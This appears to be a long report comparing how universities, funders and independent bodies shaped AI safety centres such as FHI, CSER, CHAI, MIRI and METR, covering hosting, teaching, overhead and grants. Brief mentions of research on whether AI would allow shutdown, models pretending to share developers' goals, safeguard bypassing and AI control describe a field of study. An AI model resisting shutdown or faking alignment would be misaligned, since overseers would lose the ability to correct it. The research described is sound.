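In November 2023, Cambridge brought together CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which develops AI systems, to form the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute and the Faculty of Philosophy are separate units of the School of Arts and Humanities. FHI had looked for a new home within Oxford but never found one. The Cambridge arrangement shows that a humanities school can house technical AI research, including work on language processing and robotics.

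CFI's teaching predated the institute. Its master's course in AI ethics was already entering its fourth year, and its students included senior people from most of the major technology companies. Teaching was a big change for CSER, whose one-year master's course, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, was due to take its first students in October 2025.

Cambridge needed teachers for the course, so it advertised two four-year posts for assistant professors, the rank it used to call lecturer. Under the advertisement, *Assistant Professor* (2024), they would design the curriculum, do most of the teaching and coordinate the marking. They would also have to publish in appropriate journals and apply for outside grants. An applicant from a suitable discipline might also report to another faculty or department, which could bring useful colleagues but would give an established discipline more say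 over the work.

Cambridge advertised these posts in July 2024 with a deadline 12 days later, and again in September under the same reference number. It may not have found the right people the first time, or it may have wanted more applicants. Either way, the second deadline came two months after the first, even with a well-disposed host.

The move has therefore brought lectureships to CSER, but mostly not permanent ones. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, an advertisement for a post starting in 2026, offered funding for an initial three years. The better FHI contracts were at least as long. The job in the institute that Cambridge advertised as permanent in 2026 was administrative (University of Cambridge, *Institute Manager*, 2026). FHI's difficulties after Tanya Singh left suggest that such a post may be more valuable than it sounds.

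### The price of a master's course

Teaching takes time away from research. According to the University of Cambridge, each student on CSER's master's course receives ten hours of individual supervision, and the class has at least 48 hours of seminars. A class of 20 would need 200 hours of supervision a year, plus time to prepare seminars, mark essays and read applications. FHI's researchers had none of these duties.

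A course also changes whom a centre wants to hire. CSER looked for two people with complementary backgrounds, in fields that could include AI, food security, asteroids or nuclear weapons. That range suits a course on global risk, but a centre that must cover a syllabus will find it harder to appoint a third AI expert while nobody can teach biosecurity. Bostrom mocked Oxford's philosophers for replacing one specialist in ancient philosophy with another. The same habit could protect CSER, because a university that has promised students a course on global risk has a reason to replace whoever teaches it.

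CSER will also offer its own doctorate, with the first students due to start in October 2027. Doctoral students can work on one question for several years, and they may revive some of the specialised research that a broad master's course discourages. Their work will still have to satisfy peer reviewers, so the pressure for academic legibility will remain.

### Doctoral students at Berkeley

CHAI had much less need to justify its work to its host. It is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab, and its founder, Stuart Russell, is a former chair of Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. CHAI's stated purpose is to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial" systems. It concentrates on AI, so alignment does not compete for attention with other risks such as volcanic eruptions.

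Doctoral students do much of the research at CHAI. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) records that they published 32 papers in the year to April 2023. Four finished their doctorates and moved to DeepMind, Carnegie Mellon University, another position in the Berkeley lab, and FAR.AI, a new AI safety research organisation. CHAI added three postdocs and two graduate students that year.

A doctorate in computer science at Berkeley commonly takes five years or more, so a student there can have twice as much time as a researcher on an FHI contract. A good student can also leave with a qualification that any university or company recognises. FHI paid for doctoral scholarships, but its students needed a place in one of Oxford's existing degree programmes.

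The drawback is that students must publish in venues computer scientists respect, which are mostly annual conferences with fixed deadlines and strict page limits. A result has to be small enough to finish and explain in time. The report lists 12 papers under Russell's name, and eight appeared at conferences on machine learning, statistics or robotics. FHI's members could publish a long technical report whenever they liked. A Berkeley student could too, but it would do less for the student's career.

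### Learning what people want

CHAI's best-known line of research studies how a machine can learn what people want. Its central model is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. The machine begins with a probability for each possible preference, θ. When the person takes an action, a, the machine updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule:

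P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

Suppose a household robot assigns equal probability to its owner wanting a tidy desk and wanting the papers left alone. The robot tidies up, and the owner puts the papers back. If an owner who wanted the papers left alone would put them back 90% of the time, and one who wanted a tidy desk would do so only 10% of the time, the robot should now assign a 90% probability to the owner wanting them left alone. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the updated probabilities, which may be to ask a question first. CHAI's researchers also used this framework to study whether a machine would let people switch it off.

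Computer scientists already knew how to judge every part of this. The game came from game theory, the updating from probability theory and the idea of reward from reinforcement learning. In the late 1990s, Russell had also helped to found inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer goals from behaviour. CHAI could therefore pursue an eccentric worry openly, because Russell already had suitable tools and a department full of people who used them.

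One paper in Russell's report, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, is about how much a machine can learn about a reward from data. A basic limit is that watching a perfectly rational person would never reveal whether every reward had been doubled, because doubling them all leaves the best course of action unchanged. This kind of analysis turns the vague fear that a machine might learn the wrong goal into a mathematical problem with a checkable answer. Other papers are about what a machine should do when its teachers have different kinds of expertise.

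CHAI's students could also run large experiments. They and their collaborators, including Sergey Levine, another Berkeley professor, found a way to beat Go programs that were far better than any human player, using a strategy that would not fool a person. FHI never became a centre for experiments on this scale. The Berkeley work suggests that being in a university was not the only reason, because a computer science department had the students, equipment and senior colleagues that a philosophy faculty lacked.

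### What Berkeley left aside

FHI studied questions that CHAI mostly left to others, such as humanity's long-term prospects and whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration. These questions are hard to turn into machine learning conference papers. Berkeley's computer scientists did not need to forbid this work, because few students who wanted to do it would have applied to a computer science programme.

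The more surprising gap was in work on large language models. CHAI's 2023 report covers the year ChatGPT appeared, but only two of the graduate student papers it lists deal directly with language models or with alignment in modern deep learning generally, and both were working papers. Timing explains part of this, since students had begun most of these projects before ChatGPT came out, but large language models had been attracting attention since 2020. Russell, CHAI's founder, also preferred systems with provably good behaviour, and he pointed out that nobody knows the principles by which a trained language model works. His views probably explain the gap better than any university rule.

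CHAI's work also went beyond mathematics. It studied the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, and one of its scientists co-wrote a brief on them for the US Supreme Court. Russell advised legislators on the EU's AI Act and argued for a ban on AI weapons. Faculty at Berkeley are evidently free to take part in politics, at least when they have tenure and a reputation like Russell's.

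CHAI was still active in 2026, when it invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its tenth annual workshop and described its work as the technical foundations of safe and beneficial AI (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2026). Its team includes psychologists as well as computer scientists, according to a summary of its staff page by the Longterm Wiki (2026), an automatically compiled reference site. In 2023, CHAI relied on gifts from independent donors and had only just held its first government-funded workshop. A large workshop is a sign of influence, but weak evidence of how many students CHAI now has or how secure its funding is.

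### Comparison with Oxford

| | FHI | CSER | CFI | CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Faculty of Philosophy | Institute for Technology and Humanity | Institute for Technology and Humanity | Berkeley AI Research Lab |
| Standing of its leaders | Famous director on poor terms with the faculty | Eminent founders, but later directors on fixed terms | Academic director also co-directs the parent institute | Founder is a senior professor and former department chair |
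| Degrees | None of its own | Master's from 2025, doctorate from 2027 | Master's, in its fourth year by 2023 | Supervises doctoral students in Berkeley's programmes |
| Typical posts | Two or three years | Mostly fixed-term, plus one endowed chair | Teaching and research posts | Professors, postdocs and doctoral students |

Short contracts are the clearest pressure common to Oxford and Cambridge. CSER also had to fund its staff through one grant after another. But there is no public record of Cambridge or Berkeley stopping a centre from hiring or raising money, the restrictions that harmed FHI most.

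The host's discipline mattered more at Berkeley than at Cambridge. CHAI's research looks much like the rest of AI research at Berkeley, while CSER has employed geoscientists, historians and computer scientists in a school of arts and humanities. A centre can therefore survive without fitting its host's discipline if the host does not expect it to fit.

### Whether teaching keeps a centre open

Centres may last longer when universities can teach and examine their subject. A degree brings in fees, and closing a centre is more awkward when it has students halfway through a course. The best evidence is that Cambridge made a permanent director's post at CSER depend on the master's course. Cambridge set this condition in advance, so the connection can't have been invented later to explain CSER's survival. CFI also fits the pattern. Its original ten years of funding were due to end at about this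 point, and in 2026 it still had an associate professor directing a master's course, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People*.

But FHI lasted 19 years without a degree of its own, longer than any of these three centres has existed so far, and CSER went 13 years before its first master's students were due. GPI is an even more awkward case, because any good philosophy department could have taught its work, yet GPI closed after seven years. It had no degree, so one could still make the narrower claim that a centre must run a course, not just be capable of it. CSER's course is too new to test that claim.

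The cause may also run the other way, since universities are most likely to give teaching posts to centres they already want to keep. Cambridge is unlikely to have approved a new master's course, hired people to teach it and planned a doctorate if it had expected to close CSER the following year.

Strong support from senior academics explains the three surviving centres at least as well. Rees's friendship with Feinberg led to an endowed chair, and Russell could supervise students and attract donors without another discipline's endorsement. GPI also counts against this explanation, because its founding director was a respected member of the faculty that housed it, although she had handed over the directorship before it closed. CHAI would be in a similar position if Russell left, because its doctoral students need professors to supervise them and the department could reasonably replace him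 with someone who works on a different part of AI.

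## What funders' terms allowed and ruled out

A centre can work only on questions that someone will pay for, even if its host permits any question. Outside donors paid for most of the research at the Oxford and Berkeley centres, so some of the apparent influence of universities may have come from funders. Grant records and overhead policies help to separate the two, because they show who paid, for what purpose and through which organisation. They show much less about rejected proposals, which funders seldom publish.

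### Gifts, contracts and endowments

A centre can spend unrestricted funding on anything within its mission. The Hewlett Foundation's *Indirect Cost Policy* (2019) describes general operating grants as flexible funds and exempts them from its rules on overhead. Unrestricted funding is scarce. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), a charity that housed several effective altruist projects in Oxford, received £30.5 million in donations and grants in the year to June 2024, of which £27.9 million was restricted. The following year it received £11.2 million, of which £7.3 million was restricted, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025).

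Even "general support" can come with a fairly detailed plan. Open Philanthropy's page on its 2018 grant, *Global Priorities Institute*, lists plans for three early-career fellows in philosophy or economics, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars. Open Philanthropy gave another $3.3 million in 2020 for more fellows in the same two disciplines. The plan was GPI's own and neither the donor nor the faculty had to impose it, so GPI's focus on philosophy and economics cannot be attributed solely to its host.

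Funders also have more control over research under a contract than through a gift. A donor can name a purpose for a gift but is not owed a product in return, while a research contract commits the university to specified work, usually with deadlines and terms on publication and intellectual property. A contract therefore leaves the university more to negotiate before work can start.

An endowment gives a researcher the most protection but costs the donor the most. A researcher at the bottom of Oxford's grade 10, a senior grade, costs £84,187 a year including pension and tax (University of Oxford, 2026). Paying that person permanently would take an endowment of about £2.1 million, if the university can safely spend 4% of it each year. The same money spent directly would pay five such people for five years. A donor who expects very powerful AI within a decade or two would usually prefer the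 five people. An endowed chair like the one at CSER makes more sense for a subject that a university expects to study for generations.

### What a university keeps from £1 million

Overhead is the part of a grant that the host institution takes to cover shared costs. Research Councils UK divided these into estates costs, such as maintenance, utilities and security, and indirect costs, such as the library, central computing and the finance and personnel departments.

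British universities generally calculate the full charge per researcher. A university adds up the support costs of its research and divides them by its number of full-time researchers, according to the University of Strathclyde's *Estates & indirect rates*. A University of Cambridge briefing note gives rates of £7,251 for estates and £58,495 for indirect costs, a total of £65,746 a year for each full-time, office-based researcher. The charge is the same for a new postdoc and a professor.

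Philanthropists often limit how much they will pay towards a university's indirect costs, or overhead. The *Policy on Indirect Costs* of Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) limits universities to 10% of a project's direct costs, which are the costs of the project itself. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund copied this limit, and OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy* sets the same one for its grants.

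Suppose a foundation gives £1 million to employ postdocs, and each costs £56,430 a year. That salary is an assumption, taken from the middle of Oxford's usual postdoctoral scale. Under the two overhead rules, the grant pays for:

- 10% cap: £1,000,000 ÷ (£56,430 × 1.10) = 16.1 researcher-years
- Full Cambridge rate: £1,000,000 ÷ (£56,430 + £65,746) = 8.2 researcher-years

The table repeats the calculation for senior researchers and for a project that spends half the grant on computing. It leaves out pay rises and combines Oxford salaries with Cambridge charges.

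| Use of the £1m grant | Assumed cost per person per year | Researcher-years, 10% cap | Researcher-years, full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdocs only | £56,430 | 16.1 | 8.2 |
| Senior researchers only | £84,187 | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| Postdocs, plus £500,000 of computing | £56,430 | 7.2 | 4.1 |

The cap on overhead roughly doubles the number of postdocs a grant can fund. It makes less difference for senior staff, because Cambridge's per-person charge is a smaller fraction of their cost. The charge does not apply to expensive computing, so full overhead does not penalise experiments more than theory. If universities discouraged experimental alignment research, this way of calculating overhead was probably not the reason.

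The university still has to cover the shared costs that a donor declines to pay. By Cambridge's accounting, 16.1 researcher-years would need about £1.06 million of support, of which the capped grant supplies only £91,000. The university therefore appears to lose almost as much as the donor gives. The real loss would be smaller because some costs, such as running a library, barely rise with one more researcher, but staff would still have to process the extra contracts and expenses.

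This suggests a less hostile explanation for some of FHI's trouble with its faculty. If Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million award in 2018 carried a similar cap, it would have given the faculty many new staff to administer but comparatively little money for administrators. The donor's terms would then have partly caused the delays that FHI's researchers saw as faculty bureaucracy.

Universities accept other funding that falls short of the full cost. The British research councils normally pay 80% of it, so £1 million from a council would support about 10.2 postdoc-years, with the university adding £250,000. Under the University of Reading's *Pricing policy*, charities that award grants by open competition can pay little more than direct costs. The university asks for at least the full cost when a charity commissions research or chooses a recipient without a competition, although it will negotiate.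 Donors in AI safety have often approached centres directly, so a university with rules like Reading's would initially ask them for at least the full cost.

OpenAI may pay a grant in annual instalments after a light review of progress. This could create another difficulty because Oxford requires whole contracts to be funded in advance.

### Paying through an outside charity

Open Philanthropy sometimes paid its grants for a centre to an outside charity instead of the host university. These are its main grants of both kinds for GPI and Berkeley's CHAI.

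| Awarded | For | Amount | Paid through | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | CHAI | $5.6m over five years | Berkeley | Launching the centre |
| 2017 | CHAI | $0.4m | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Contractors and support staff |
| 2018 | GPI | £2.4m over five years | Americans for Oxford | Fellows, operations staff and office |
| 2019 | CHAI | $0.7m over two years | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Machine-learning researchers and other support |
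| After 2019 | CHAI | $1.1m | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Computing cluster |
| 2020 | GPI | $3.3m | Oxford | Fellows |
| 2021 | CHAI | $12.0m over five years | Berkeley | Research and student training |
| 2021 | GPI | £2.4m over four years | Oxford | General support |
| February 2023 | GPI | £2.1m | Effective Ventures | Operational costs |
| October 2023 | GPI | £2.4m | Effective Ventures and Oxford | Operational costs |

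At Oxford, the outside charity mostly paid the costs of supporting research, rather than for the research itself. Open Philanthropy's February 2023 grant for GPI, sent entirely through Effective Ventures, was for operational costs. Open Philanthropy also gave a separate £1.5 million for office space that FHI shared with several other organisations. A charity can rent rooms, hire an assistant or pay a contractor under its own rules, without waiting for a university to create a project code or authorise a post.

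Oxford kept the more important powers. GPI's fellows were university employees, so the faculty still controlled their appointments and contracts. An outside charity that paid for a fellow's desk could not appoint an Oxford research fellow or stop Oxford from closing the institute.

GPI closed before it had completely run out of money. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) held £760,174 for it in June 2024 and £268,159 on 30 June 2025, a month before the closure. The charity's accounts record only £4,213 of the difference as spending. The rest appears as negative income, which is how the charity records charges for its central services, though a refund to a donor might look the same. The remaining money would have paid fewer than five postdocs for a year, even if its terms had allowed this, and the accounts do not show whether anyone had offered more.

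Using an outside charity also meant depending on another host. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 but remained part of Effective Ventures until 15 November 2024. In its last months there, it contributed £5,250 to the running costs of Wytham Abbey, which the charity had bought for conferences. Effective Ventures later sold the abbey for £6 million, after writing down its value by £8.6 million.

The charity was not a particularly cheap host either. In the year to June 2025, its support costs equalled 40% of the direct costs of its activities, excluding the grants it made, up from 36% the year before. Those figures may not be typical, because they include offices and legal fees and the charity was preparing to wind down. They are still far above the 10% that its largest donor now allows universities.

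Open Philanthropy gave Effective Ventures £7.1 million in the year to June 2025, more than half of the charity's income. One of the charity's three trustees, Eli Rose, worked for Open Philanthropy and had significant influence over some of its decisions about funding the charity's projects. Effective Ventures disclosed this and had a conflict-of-interest policy, but a centre that escaped its university's rules by becoming one of the charity's projects still moved closer to its main funder.

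### Berkeley's grants

Open Philanthropy (2016) gave $5,555,550 to launch CHAI. Stuart Russell thought the centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He already had roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. He had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for at least $7 million. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, because competition for such grants was fierce and it knew of no other donor likely to provide substantial funding soon.

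The grant page lists optional topics, including inferring people's values from text and video, handling goals that contain vague terms such as "health", and the properties of ideal value systems. Some of these are quite philosophical, so CHAI's later focus on mathematical models of learning was narrower than its funder's list. That focus probably came from Russell, his students and the standards of computer science.

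Open Philanthropy also hoped that a well-funded academic centre would establish this work as part of mainstream machine learning and AI, and would encourage more researchers to take it up. If CHAI's students wrote papers that ordinary AI conferences accepted, that served the funder's aim and shouldn't be counted as Berkeley diverting the centre from its mission.

In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CHAI with $11,955,246 over five years, a figure it revised in 2024, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* (2021). Good Ventures is the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of Open Philanthropy's money. The grant's purpose was again broad, to help CHAI expand its research and train more students.

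American universities calculate overhead as a percentage of direct costs, and Berkeley's negotiated rate is 60.5%, according to the University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025). The university applies the same formulas to private funders and the government, according to its *Background on Rate Agreements*, so a donor that sets a low cap on overhead is asking for an exception. At today's rates, a grant the size of CHAI's first would leave about $5.1 million for research under a 10% cap and $3.5 million at 60.5%. The actual gap would be somewhat smaller, since universities normally exempt large equipment and some other costs from overhead.

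CHAI needed support that even a friendly computer science department could not easily provide. Open Philanthropy remarked in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. It therefore paid the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an independent charity, to hire contractors and part-time staff for CHAI. BERI had already provided web development and helped with events, and it expected to supply software developers and research engineers.

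The later grants supported the research much more directly. Open Philanthropy paid for machine-learning researchers whom BERI itself hired, then gave BERI $1,126,160 to buy computing resources, help set up a cluster for CHAI and employ a part-time administrator to look after it.

The donor could have sent all its money to Berkeley but chose to pay another organisation for engineers and computers, which is some of the best evidence that university procedures hinder experiments more than theory. The arrangement also suggests that the obstacle was manageable. The three grants to BERI in the table total $2.2 million, compared with $17.5 million given directly to CHAI. FHI used an outside charity for its office and administration, but does not seem to have used one to build a comparable team of engineers.

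### Public calls for alignment research

Before the 2020s, researchers who wanted government money for alignment work usually had to present it as something else. Public agencies have since begun to ask for alignment research by name, sometimes with help from the donors who funded the early centres.

In 2023 the NSF opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with $5 million from Open Philanthropy. It invited American universities and non-profit research organisations to design machine-learning systems whose safety they could establish with high confidence. It excluded projects that would improve safety only by making a system better at ordinary tasks. Under the NSF's general rules at the time, researchers had to make their published papers freely available within a year.

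The programme gave alignment research a government agency's approval and an academic review process. It also favoured people who could state a safety property precisely and test it. A computer scientist at CHAI could have written a suitable proposal fairly easily, but a philosopher at GPI studying the moral status of digital minds could not. The call imposed this restriction, so it would have applied at any university.

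The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million, defined the subject more broadly. Its research agenda included computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). It also covered AI control, or ways to use a model safely even if it might be working against its operators. Universities, non-profits and companies in many countries could apply for grants of £50,000 to £1 million. This government programme for independent research drew partly on companies that sell AI, with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its partners.

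In February 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, issued a call for technical safety research that was larger than either. The funder expected to spend about $40 million on 21 research areas, including attempts to bypass models' safeguards, models that only pretend to share their developers' goals, and theoretical work on how training shapes behaviour. Academics, independent organisations and individuals could begin with a proposal of about 300 words. This made it very easy for researchers with unusual ideas to start an application, though those at universities would still need their host's approval before accepting a grant.

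All three programmes were open to organisations outside universities, so a researcher who found a host university too slow could apply with the same idea from an independent non-profit. That option barely existed when FHI was seeking EU funding in 2006. But all three calls concentrated on technical work, so they would have helped FHI's alignment researchers a great deal and its philosophers much less.

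### American limits on overhead

Since 2025 the US government has tried to pay universities much less overhead. On 12 June that year a senior Pentagon official signed a memorandum capping overhead on their research awards at 15%, instead of their negotiated rates. The universities sued, and on 18 July a court suspended the cap while the case continued, according to the Pentagon's *Notice on Indirect Cost Rates for Assistance Awards* (2025). Courts also blocked similar caps at the NSF and the National Institutes of Health.

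Universities went to court over a 15% limit on overhead from federal grants, yet they accept 10% from Coefficient Giving. They can afford to take some philanthropic money on worse terms because federal grants pay for a large part of their laboratories and administration. On $1 million of direct costs, Berkeley would receive $605,000 in overhead at its negotiated rate and $150,000 under the federal limit. Losing that difference on hundreds of grants would give it a strong reason to refuse gifts that pay even less overhead.

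A federal limit would affect alignment research mostly indirectly. CHAI relied mainly on private gifts in 2023, so a limit would not have affected most of its income, but its doctoral students still depended on a department that other grants helped to maintain. The threat is probably greater for researchers without a loyal donor, who need public programmes such as the NSF's to enter the field.

### Dependence on a few donors

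Some critics think that like-minded donors narrowed the field more than universities did. In 2021 Carla Cremer, the former FHI research scholar, called for breaking up big funding bodies and for research groups to rely less on effective altruists and technology billionaires. These critics worry that researchers who all need the same donor will learn what it likes and keep quiet about ideas it might find foolish or threatening. A centre could then be completely free from its university and still have a narrow agenda.

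The clearest example is Good Ventures' refusal to fund research on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore funding this research, and FHI and GPI had both worked on the question. The refusal came when Good Ventures decided in 2024 to stop funding several areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk.

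This refusal is specific, dated and about a research topic. Nobody has produced an equally clear case of Oxford's philosophy faculty objecting to a question that FHI wanted to study, so on the public record the donor restricted the choice of subject more clearly than the host did. The comparison is a little unfair to the donor, because Open Philanthropy explained its decision publicly and the faculty has explained almost nothing.

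The decision affected only Good Ventures' own money, and GPI's philosophers continued to publish about digital minds. By contrast, when Oxford stopped FHI from raising funds, FHI could not turn to any other donor. Good Ventures later changed its position on digital minds and became willing to consider some work on macrostrategy, FHI's old speciality, but this would do little for any researcher who had already left the field for lack of a salary.

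Defenders of these donors reply that nobody else would have paid. Sandberg observes that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a known track record, a clear target and an obvious home in one discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. Open Philanthropy could not find another large funder for CHAI in 2016, although Russell was one of the best-known computer scientists in the world. Without these donors, there would probably have been less research on advanced AI and more of the loosely related projects that FHI took on in its early years to pay its staff.

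The reply is convincing for the period before about 2020. It is weaker now that governments and AI companies also fund alignment research, because researchers may be able to take a question that one donor rejects to another. It remains strong for subjects that the newer funding calls leave out, including much of the philosophy that FHI and GPI did, because a change in one foundation's preferences can still affect that work more than anything a university does.

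The terms of a gift may matter more than its size. Sandberg concludes that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is more valuable than a large sum. Much of FHI's biggest grant, for example, went unspent.

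## What independent organisations and company teams could do, and what bound them

Researchers who found a university too slow could, in principle, take their questions to an independent organisation or an AI company, where they would not have to deal with a faculty's appointment panels or a university's contracts office. But both had their own constraints, some stricter than any Oxford is known to have imposed on FHI's research.

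### Mathematics outside the disciplines

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, is older than any of the university centres. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, a survey of the field for donors, describes MIRI's mathematics as "unlikely to be produced by academics". One of MIRI's best-known results, logical induction, is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI also studied how a system could reason well about the larger world that contains it. A philosophy faculty or a mathematics department might each have hosted some of this work, but it is hard to imagine either appointing a whole team to do it.

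Academic publishing still influenced MIRI. Nate Soares, then its executive director, explained in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that its aim was "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700 in ways a student can now avoid. The answers this kind of work produces usually sound obvious once stated, and Soares knew of no venue in AI for a paper whose main result was that its author had become slightly less confused. He apologised that the papers he had written for academic publication explained poorly what had confused him.

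MIRI had no host institution, so this pressure came from journals and conferences. Soares was free to put less time into papers, and did. A researcher on a two-year Oxford contract who did the same would have had little to show the next employer.

### Private by default

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new results private, releasing a result only when it explicitly chose to, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. The policy covered a new research programme in which engineers built software to test MIRI's ideas, including methods that people might find easier to understand and control than the usual ones in machine learning.

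Soares's main worry was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He used two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of a number between 4 and 9 lies between 2 and 3. This limits how large the error could be but does not speed up the calculation, so a similar alignment result would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. A similar alignment result might have dangerous uses many years later, and Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind MIRI had found.

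Soares also thought that working in public inhibited his colleagues. They tended to avoid any idea that might turn out to be dangerous, sometimes without quite noticing, and this ruled out much of what they needed to explore. Researchers at MIRI's closed retreats said that they could think more freely there. These researchers already feared that their ideas might be dangerous, and Soares does not compare what the open and closed sessions produced. But by their account, they had avoided questions for a reason unrelated to any host or funder.

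Soares himself listed the policy's drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge recruits, would get less criticism from researchers elsewhere, and could not speed up other people's work by sharing insights. Donors would also struggle to tell whether its research deserved support. He expected MIRI to face most of these drawbacks in full. At least one donor, who wrote the 2018 literature review and had given to MIRI for years, soon declined to give again, mainly because of the policy.

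The effect on other donors is less clear. MIRI (2018) reports that its fundraiser, announced four days after Soares's post, raised $946,981 from 345 people, which was above its first target of $500,000 but below its second of $1.2 million.

A university would have struggled to accommodate MIRI's policy of keeping most of its results secret. Contracts offices like Loughborough's try to protect the freedom to publish, and appointment panels judge candidates largely by their papers. FHI left some of its work unpublished, but few young academics could keep most of their results secret for several years without harming their careers. MIRI's independence therefore let it work in a way that a host would probably have discouraged, as well as on an unusual subject.

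In December 2020 MIRI reported that the new programme had largely failed to meet its leaders' hopes and that they would stop focusing on it. Most outsiders had not seen the work, so they could not have pointed out its flaws earlier or learned much from its failure. Academic referees might not have helped, since Soares often met people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood their purpose. But the policy also shut out researchers who cared about the same problems, and Soares had acknowledged that this was a real drawback.

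### From research to a public campaign

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put public communication and policy ahead of research. It no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to halt the development of AI that surpasses human ability. The announcement reversed the position Soares had taken in 2018, when he wrote that too much of the field's effort was already going into outreach and that MIRI's strength lay in other work. In September 2025 Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller.

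Bostrom wanted FHI to be able to change subject whenever a more important one appeared. MIRI, which needed only its own board and enough donors to agree, went as far as moving from mathematics to software and then to campaigning in about seven years. Individual professors can campaign too, as Stuart Russell did against AI weapons, but a university would find it much more awkward to employ an entire centre that had mostly given up research in order to campaign against an industry.

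### Hiring and pay without a host

Independent organisations can form quickly. In September 2023 a team that tested AI models announced plans to leave its parent, a small non-profit called the Alignment Research Center. Eleven weeks later it was a separate organisation named METR, according to METR's list of updates. FHI considered leaving Oxford but never did. Leaving would have been harder for FHI because it would have had to move university employees and grants held by the university, while METR's parent was already independent.

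METR has also raised money faster than FHI ever did, with about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It can employ staff without outside approval, and its website lists 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, or roughly one for every four researchers.

Independent organisations could still be slow to hire. MIRI reported that it aimed to add ten researchers in 2018 and 2019 and had added two by its fundraiser in late 2018. No university had to approve these posts, and MIRI had enough money to expand. But it wanted people who shared its unusual taste in research, and until recently it had only known how to use what Soares called a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician.

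Redwood Research, a non-profit founded in Berkeley in 2021, is a better comparison for the experimental laboratory that FHI never became. Open Philanthropy gave it about $20 million in 2021 and 2022, slightly more than the largest award FHI received. In November 2021 Redwood invited applications for a three-week machine learning course that began in early January. It could therefore select a class of possible recruits and start working with them in about the time Oxford might need to appoint one person.

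Redwood had staffing problems despite its money and speed. An anonymous 2023 article on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, complained that Redwood lacked senior machine-learning researchers. Open Philanthropy had noticed a similar weakness at FHI in 2017. Redwood had no faculty to block its appointments, so at least part of FHI's difficulty probably came from a general shortage of experienced people willing to do this work.

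AI companies could outbid both universities and independent organisations for staff. Anthropic has advertised alignment posts at more than $300,000 a year plus shares, and the salary alone is several times that of an Oxford postdoc. An independent organisation can ignore university pay scales if its donors agree, but a non-profit has no shares to offer. Independent groups can therefore compete more easily with universities than with companies, especially for the senior people whom FHI and Redwood lacked.

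### METR's access to the companies

METR studies whether developers might lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses extensive free access to their models. It also needs information that only the companies have. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, while many risks depend on how companies use and govern their models internally.

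In 2026 Anthropic gave METR much more access. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, in which METR had access to internal data and interviewed staff. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much AI was responsible. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

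METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore could not check most of the assessment's reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. METR had secured the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

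Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and a safety organisation has its own reasons not to help other companies build powerful AI faster. The explanation is also convenient, because secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on grounds of commercial sensitivity. Nobody outside the two organisations can judge whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to.

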